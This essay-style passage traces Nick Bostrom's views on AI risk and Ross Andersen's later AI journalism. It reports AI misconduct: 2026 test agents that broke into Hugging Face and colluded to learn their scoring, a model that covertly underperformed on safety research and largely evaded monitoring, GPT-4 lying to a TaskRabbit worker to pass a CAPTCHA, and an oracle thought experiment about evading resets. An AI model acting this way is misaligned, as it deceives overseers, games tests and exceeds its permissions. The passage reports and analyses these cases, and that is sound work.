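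A reply on the economist Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions whether the danger is growing. Many people in technology believe that small groups can do more and more damage with germs, bombs or computers, but the post's writer had not yet seen a data series showing this. The writer also warned against basing general policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. The demand for data is reasonable, though a series based on past weapons would be weak evidence about a discovery unlike any before it.

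### Should anyone slow AI down?

Bostrom told Andersen that he did not advocate slower technological progress, both because stopping it permanently would itself be an existential catastrophe and because the money, curiosity and institutions behind it would make it very hard to stop.

Both reasons are about technology as a whole. Bostrom had argued since 2002 for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he repeated this in 2019. On this view, vaccines should come before engineered viruses, for example, and delaying a dangerous invention by even a month could matter.

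Later campaigns have targeted AI alone. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, asked for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

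Bostrom's first reason is a weak objection to this statement, because the prohibition could end, but it applies directly to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

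His second reason has held up so far, though less firmly than in 2023. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. But Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill alongside calls from industry and government for a pause, and some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

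Bostrom summed up his 2026 paper on timing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argued that developers should move quickly until they can build a machine with human-level abilities, then be ready to pause briefly to test the actual system before putting it to full use. He warned that an earlier or badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programs, or turn into a permanent ban. He most favored a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra safety work, but he estimated that this lead would be only a few months.

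Futurism's *Matrix Math*, which quotes Bostrom calling himself a "fretful optimist", presents this as a change of direction, but he already opposed giving up technology in 2012. He also does not fully endorse the 2026 paper's standpoint. When a reader on a web forum questioned its focus on people now alive, he replied that he would not argue this was the correct view.

### The case against the fear

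Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was one of the best-known critics of Bostrom's book. In an essay published in December 2014, he argued that people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy. A program can excel at a task without having aims of its own, just as a calculator does not start doing sums for its own purposes. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

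In 2016 Etzioni also surveyed fellows of a leading association of AI researchers, asking when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, and 92.5% said it would take more than 25 years or never happen. Ten years have now passed without a machine that greatly exceeds people in almost every field. But AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics, so the danger no longer seems as remote as Ng's comparison suggested.

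In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a stronger case, one that does not depend on AI staying weak. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that a machine is dangerous because of its power over the world, and that people decide how much of that power to give it. Hospitals, banks and armies have reasons to adopt a new system slowly, and they learn how well it works at each step. A machine that took orders as literally as the paperclip maker would fail at small tasks long before anyone let it run a factory.

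Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that safety depends on giving the machine the right goals. Engineers can limit what it may access, monitor it, build in ways to stop it, and use other AI systems to defend against it. The two would rather make society resilient in these ways than restrict who can build AI, because restrictions concentrate power in a few organizations whose failure could then be disastrous.

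Bostrom's 2012 paper contains an answer to the point about small errands. A machine that planned well enough would do them perfectly, because good behavior would win it more freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on like any other. The dispute therefore depends on whether people would notice a deceptive machine before it had enough power to do irreparable harm.

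The two have since clarified how far their claim extends. In November 2025 they published a joint essay with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. Much of their remaining disagreement is about when such systems will arrive and how fast they will spread.

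### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

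This is hard to reconcile with Etzioni's comparison of AI to a calculator. The agents took steps nobody had asked for because those steps might help with their task, and Bostrom argues in his paper that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek information, among other things. But trying to find out how a test is scored is far less extreme than taking over the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor could also point out that the fault appeared before anyone had given the agents control of anything vital. Their argument still depends on people setting limits that work, and these limits failed at one of the world's leading AI companies.

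OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, is more troubling for them because the fault was hidden. The company gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research, without admitting it was holding back. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this, but comparing the two sets of results revealed it.

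The result does not fit Bostrom's picture neatly either. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, whereas the goals of his pi-calculating machine have nothing to do with ethics. OpenAI thought openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of these cases. An earlier model showed essentially no gap, and the company did not find the exact cause.

Some researchers draw much darker conclusions than these tests alone can support. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The agents' attention to how their test was scored fits that concern. In September, the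 Center for AI Safety reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

The events of 2026 support what Bostrom told Andersen, that the control problem is real and that researchers can study it before superintelligence exists. They also fit his view that AI danger need not look like a robot war, since the agents seem to have been trying to get a better result on a test. His timing looks less sure, because he placed AI after synthetic biology, "in the longer run", but 14 years later AI agents had carried out a real attack that nobody ordered and the home-printed virus had not appeared.

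None of this shows that AI will cause extinction. To do so, a machine would have to become too powerful for people to stop, and then kill everyone or let them die. The agents at OpenAI came nowhere near the first step, and the second would not follow automatically. Even Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was "far from certain" that everyone would die if someone deployed a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

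## Andersen's later reporting on AI

Within a year of the interview, Andersen wrote about Bostrom again, this time focusing on AI. He spent a week in Oxford in December 2012, and the online magazine Aeon published the resulting essay, *Omens*, in February 2013. Andersen was Aeon's deputy editor before he joined the staff of *The Atlantic*, according to *Lapham's Quarterly*.

Bostrom told Andersen that his focus shifted to AI while he was planning a book on near-term existential risks. He began making notes for it early in 2012, and after a few months the chapter on AI had grown so long that he moved it to a separate document and started with that instead. That document became *Superintelligence*. When the interview appeared in March 2012, AI was probably still one chapter of the planned book.

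### A machine that only answers questions

In *Omens*, one of Bostrom's colleagues explains how AI might kill everyone, which Bostrom had not done in the interview. Daniel Dewey, a former Google engineer who studied superintelligence at the institute, asked Andersen to imagine an "oracle", a machine that can only answer questions. Its builders press a button on its side whenever it solves an engineering problem, and they design it to get as many presses as possible over the entire future.

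At first the machine answers well, so people rely on it and tell it more about the world. One day they ask it to cure a rare disease. It gives them a genetic sequence for a virus, but when they print it, it turns out to be a tiny factory that the machine controls. The machine then turns much of the Earth into equipment for pressing and protecting its button. It ranks humans among the top threats to future button presses.

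The story shows how a machine could behave perfectly until it no longer needed anybody's approval. A skeptic could object that it requires people to print a sequence they do not understand and a kind of nanotechnology that nobody has built. Andersen considered some precautions the builders might take, which were to seal the machine in a mountain vault in Alaska, allow it to answer only "yes" or "no", and reset it after every question. Dewey replied that the machine might notice people using technology too advanced for them to have invented, guess that it had been reset many times, and start leaving messages for its future selves. A skeptic would dispute his assumption that the machine would be so clever that hardly any precaution could work.

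When Andersen asked whether AI was the most severe near-term threat, Dewey called this "a hypothesis we are holding lightly". io9's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid* omitted this caution and said that the thinkers in the essay considered AI much deadlier than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war. The kottke.org post on the essay, *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, quotes the passage about the oracle and mentions that the blog had linked to the interview a week earlier, nearly a year after *The Atlantic* published it.

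*Omens* also returned to the moral question that had opened the interview. Toby Ord, who later wrote *The Precipice*, had founded an organization that encourages people to give a tenth of their income to charity. He told Andersen he was not sure whether existential risk was a bigger issue than global poverty and was splitting his efforts between the two, though he found it "increasingly plausible" that existential risk was the biggest moral issue in the world.

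### Surveillance in China

Andersen was a senior editor at The Atlantic in 2016 and a deputy editor by the end of 2020. In July 2020 the magazine published *The Panopticon Is Already Here* (Andersen, 2020), his long report on how the Chinese government was using AI to watch its people.

In Xinjiang, where the government had imprisoned more than a million Uighurs, cameras matched faces to police photographs and phone apps searched for Islamic material. Andersen feared that China would extend the system to the whole country and sell it abroad. He wrote that autocrats usually fall to coups or mass protests, but both require people to organize, which might be impossible under constant automated surveillance. He thought an authoritarian bloc led by China could prevent billions of people from ever winning political freedom.

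This is close to the permanent tyranny that Bostrom had described to Andersen, although Bostrom meant a worldwide regime. It is also an example of how Bostrom's 2019 remedy for dangerous inventions might be misused. Andersen added that such systems were still in development. Government agencies were fighting over data that nobody had yet combined, and in 2018 a camera had mistaken a face on the side of a bus for a jaywalker.

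Andersen also raised the subject of superhuman AI in Beijing in 2019, when he met Yi Zeng, a computer scientist who had written a set of ethical principles for AI. Yi thought a machine with motivations, values and eventually empathy could exist by 2030. Andersen asked him to suppose that it surpassed people at everything except empathy, and that the security services demanded it for a billion robot soldiers. Yi said he would destroy his computer and leave. Andersen concluded that one scientist's conscience was a poor safeguard, because politics would shape the technology.

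### AI and nuclear weapons

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Andersen argued in *The Atlantic* against letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* starts from a war game that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution devised in 2018. Former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers had been among the players in its 115 sessions. Players learn that an enemy is considering a nuclear strike and may be able to cut the president off from the American missile forces. In many games, players who feared losing control wanted to hand the decision to retaliate to a computer.

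The game is short and stressful, and the players rarely worked out how such a computer would operate, so it is better evidence that people are tempted to use one than that they have a plan for it. One reason for the temptation is how little time there is to respond to an attack. A missile launched from another continent arrives in less than 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in 15 or fewer. New weapons might cut that to seven or eight minutes. In 2019 two American defense scholars proposed an automated system for this reason, and the Soviet Union had already built a simpler one.

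As an example of what could go wrong, Andersen described an AI trained on a game in which it used keys to open treasure chests. When researchers changed the game to have more keys than chests, the AI hoarded keys and only sometimes tried the chests. A new weapon might similarly change the behavior of a machine that commanded missiles. If several countries automated their decisions, one machine's mistake could set off the others before anyone stepped in.

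In this article, the danger comes from people giving power to a machine, which does not need to seize it. The article is also less about extinction than its tone suggests, since Andersen had written in *Omens* that a global nuclear war would likely leave some survivors. He now proposed an international treaty to keep AI out of nuclear command. He admitted that inspectors would find compliance hard to verify, but hoped the treaty would create a strong taboo.

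### Sam Altman and OpenAI

Andersen's most substantial work on AI is a profile of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. *The Atlantic* published the profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?*, online in July 2023 and in its September print issue. Andersen interviewed Altman in San Francisco, followed him to Seoul and Singapore, and spoke to many of his employees.

The article opens with Altman telling Andersen about a dangerous AI that OpenAI had built but would never release. Altman would not say what it was for. Andersen later cites it as one of the first signs that an AI might not share its makers' aims, but readers have only Altman's word for this. Hinting at an invention too dangerous to release also advertises how advanced a company's work is.

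Before releasing GPT-4, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time of Andersen's reporting, OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, to test whether the model would seek power. A team led by Elizabeth Barnes prompted it tens of thousands of times over seven months. They gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, and let it use websites and run code as long as it described its plans.

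When a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, blocked GPT-4, the model sent a picture of it to a worker it had reached through the website TaskRabbit. The worker asked jokingly whether he was talking to a robot, and GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. In its notes to the researchers, it had written that it should hide what it was and invent an excuse.

This shows that GPT-4 could deceive somebody when honesty would have got in the way of its goal, but not that it wanted power, because the researchers had supplied that goal. Barnes also said that GPT-4 did not copy itself or spread across the internet, which was her team's main concern. Altman described it as much more like a tool than a creature.

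Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, thought such a lie could be a precursor to models avoiding shutdown. The article explains that an AI might develop a survival instinct while pursuing any long-term goal, however small or harmless. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, though the article doesn't mention him or use the term.

### Sutskever's fears and Altman's odds

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was working mainly on alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue what people want. The company had promised him a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, to use over four years. He called alignment the hardest technical problem ahead.

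Sutskever pictured future AI as an automated organization rather than a single clever mind. It would be made up of many AIs working together like bees in a hive, and would be as powerful as 50 Apples or Googles. He compared training such a system to raising a child who then leaves for college, because its teachers would no longer be there to correct a misunderstanding, which might grow. The AI might also realize that people were testing it, hide what it could do, and behave differently once it was powerful. Sutskever wanted researchers to be able to find a value inside the network and direct the AI to pursue it permanently. He conceded that nobody knew how to do this, and hoped to build an AI that would help with the research.

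A few weeks before Andersen's last long conversation with Altman, Altman and Sutskever signed an open letter calling AI an extinction risk. Andersen asked Altman what he had in mind. Altman said people should take the danger seriously whether the chance of "existential calamity" was 0.5% or 50%. He said he had no exact number but was "closer to the 0.5 than the 50".

This answer is vaguer than it sounds. Any figure below about 25% is closer to 0.5% than to 50%, though the cutoff is 5% if he was thinking in orders of magnitude. He also gave no time limit. His answer fits both the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament. Even 0.5% of eight billion people is 40 million expected deaths, an extraordinary risk for a company to accept on behalf of people it never consulted.

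Altman most feared that AI would become good at designing pathogens. He described a misaligned model creating a germ that spreads fast, stays hidden for weeks and kills half the people it infects. That would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave billions alive, and under Bostrom's definition it would be existential only if civilization never recovered. Altman also worried that AI might hack into nuclear weapons systems.

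Altman favored international oversight of AI, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. But he also argued that people in democracies should cheer OpenAI on, because otherwise authoritarian governments might develop powerful AI first. Andersen thought Altman intelligent and apparently sincere, but wrote that no person, company or group of companies in one California valley should steer such a technology. Altman had said he welcomed guidance from the state, but Andersen wrote that "in a democracy, we don't need his permission". He urged Americans to speak up soon about how fast AI arrives and what it is for.

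Andersen's profile of OpenAI contains no sign of the distrust of Altman within the company, although he interviewed both Altman and Sutskever only months before the board dismissed Altman in the fall of 2023 and soon took him back. A May 2025 article in *The Atlantic*, adapted from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the article reported that Sutskever had told three board members that Altman should not have his "finger on the button". The board had already found that Altman had not been open with it about several matters, including a breach of the company's own safety procedures.

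### How much goes back to the interview?

Several of Bostrom's fears come up again in these articles. In 2012 he worried that people would print viruses. *Omens* describes a machine that tricks people into printing something worse, and by 2023 Altman was imagining an AI that designs the pathogen itself. Sutskever warned that an AI might behave differently once it was powerful, which is almost exactly what Dewey had told Andersen ten years earlier.

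Andersen's questions also changed. In 2012 he left it to Bostrom to bring up AI, but in later years he asked Yi about a superhuman machine without empathy, and asked Sutskever whether an AI might pursue a purpose other than helping humanity. When Altman recalled a youthful fear that AI would colonize the universe and leave people the solar system, Andersen asked whether he meant "as a nature reserve".

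However, the profile never mentions Bostrom, and the 2012 interview isn't needed to explain its timing. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within nine weeks, and OpenAI's chief executive had just signed a letter about extinction. Any reporter with the same access would have asked about that letter. The 2012 interview also presented almost no views but Bostrom's, whereas the profile includes critics such as Yann LeCun of Meta, who thought models like GPT-4 would never lead to superintelligence, and the linguist Emily Bender, who considered them mere mimics.

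As a counterpoint, Andersen cited an experiment by Kenneth Li, a graduate student at Harvard. Li trained a small model only on written lists of moves in the board game Othello, then found that it had formed an internal picture of the board. This is evidence that a model can learn more than which words tend to follow others, though representing a game board is far short of superintelligence.

Andersen's questions at OpenAI probably drew more on *Omens* than on the interview, because he heard the case about AI in detail while reporting *Omens* in Oxford. The institute he visited there closed in April 2024, as Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy*.

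Andersen's more recent work has not moved steadily toward the subject of extinction. By 2025 he was a staff writer at *The Atlantic* and was working on a book, according to his Bluesky profile. The Bluesky profile quotes a warning that Elon Musk could gain "more power over the human exchange of information than any previous person". Andersen's profile of Altman ends with the same concern about unaccountable power.

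Andersen's January 2026 Atlantic article, *Science is Drowning in AI Slop*, describes journals struggling to handle the many manuscripts written with chatbots. Some come from honest scientists who need help with English, and others from companies that sell fraudulent papers in bulk. A publishing director at Cambridge expected "a constant arms race" between editors and cheats. The harm is already happening, people are causing it, and science could recover from it, so it is very different from an existential risk. The article also notes that editors were already complaining about too many manuscripts in the early 19th century.

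### Does such coverage mislead?

*The Atlantic* has no agreed position on superintelligence. One of its essays, *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, says it might be rational for someone who really expects superintelligence soon to build a bunker, quit their job and join the cause. It cites the magazine's reporter Matteo Wong, who had spent time with such people and found that politics and the economy hardly mattered to them. The essay is mainly about how this talk affects people now, including users who have had breakdowns after forming relationships with chatbots. Altman had once told *The New Yorker* about his stockpile of guns, gold and gas masks. He told Andersen that he regretted mentioning it and that no gas mask would help if the worst happened.

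Critics elsewhere object more strongly. Hedges (2026), introducing an interview with the historian Jill Lepore in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, sees the greatest danger in the industry's owners, such as Altman and Musk, rather than in the technology. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, regards the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself as a Silicon Valley story from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without technical detail. He does not deny that AI can do damage. He blames the break-in at Hugging Face on reckless experiments by OpenAI, and thinks people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about whom they hurt.

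The 2012 interview is evidence against the simplest version of this criticism, that AI companies invented the fear of extinction to sell their products. Bostrom was a university philosopher with no AI product to sell, and OpenAI did not exist until more than three years later. Philosophers also seem to have had some influence on the companies. Musk, who had recommended *Superintelligence*, helped found OpenAI in 2015 with the stated aim of building such a machine safely.

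But Bostrom was a transhumanist, so he was well acquainted with technology enthusiasts. Companies can also use an idea they did not invent. Altman argues that OpenAI must hurry because authoritarian governments might win, which turns the danger into a reason to let the company continue. Who first gave a warning, or who profits from it now, also matters little to whether it is true.

Newport's complaint about missing detail applies more to the oracle in *Omens* than to the tests in the Altman profile. The profile describes what the researchers asked GPT-4 to do and what the model failed to do. Neither piece presents extinction as certain.

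Human extinction gets more public attention now than it did when a LessWrong user welcomed the interview's appearance in a mainstream magazine. WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, from November 2026, lists it among the fears that people "discussed constantly" that year. But Bostrom's main complaint was that too little is spent on preventing extinction, and more discussion does not mean that governments or companies spend enough.
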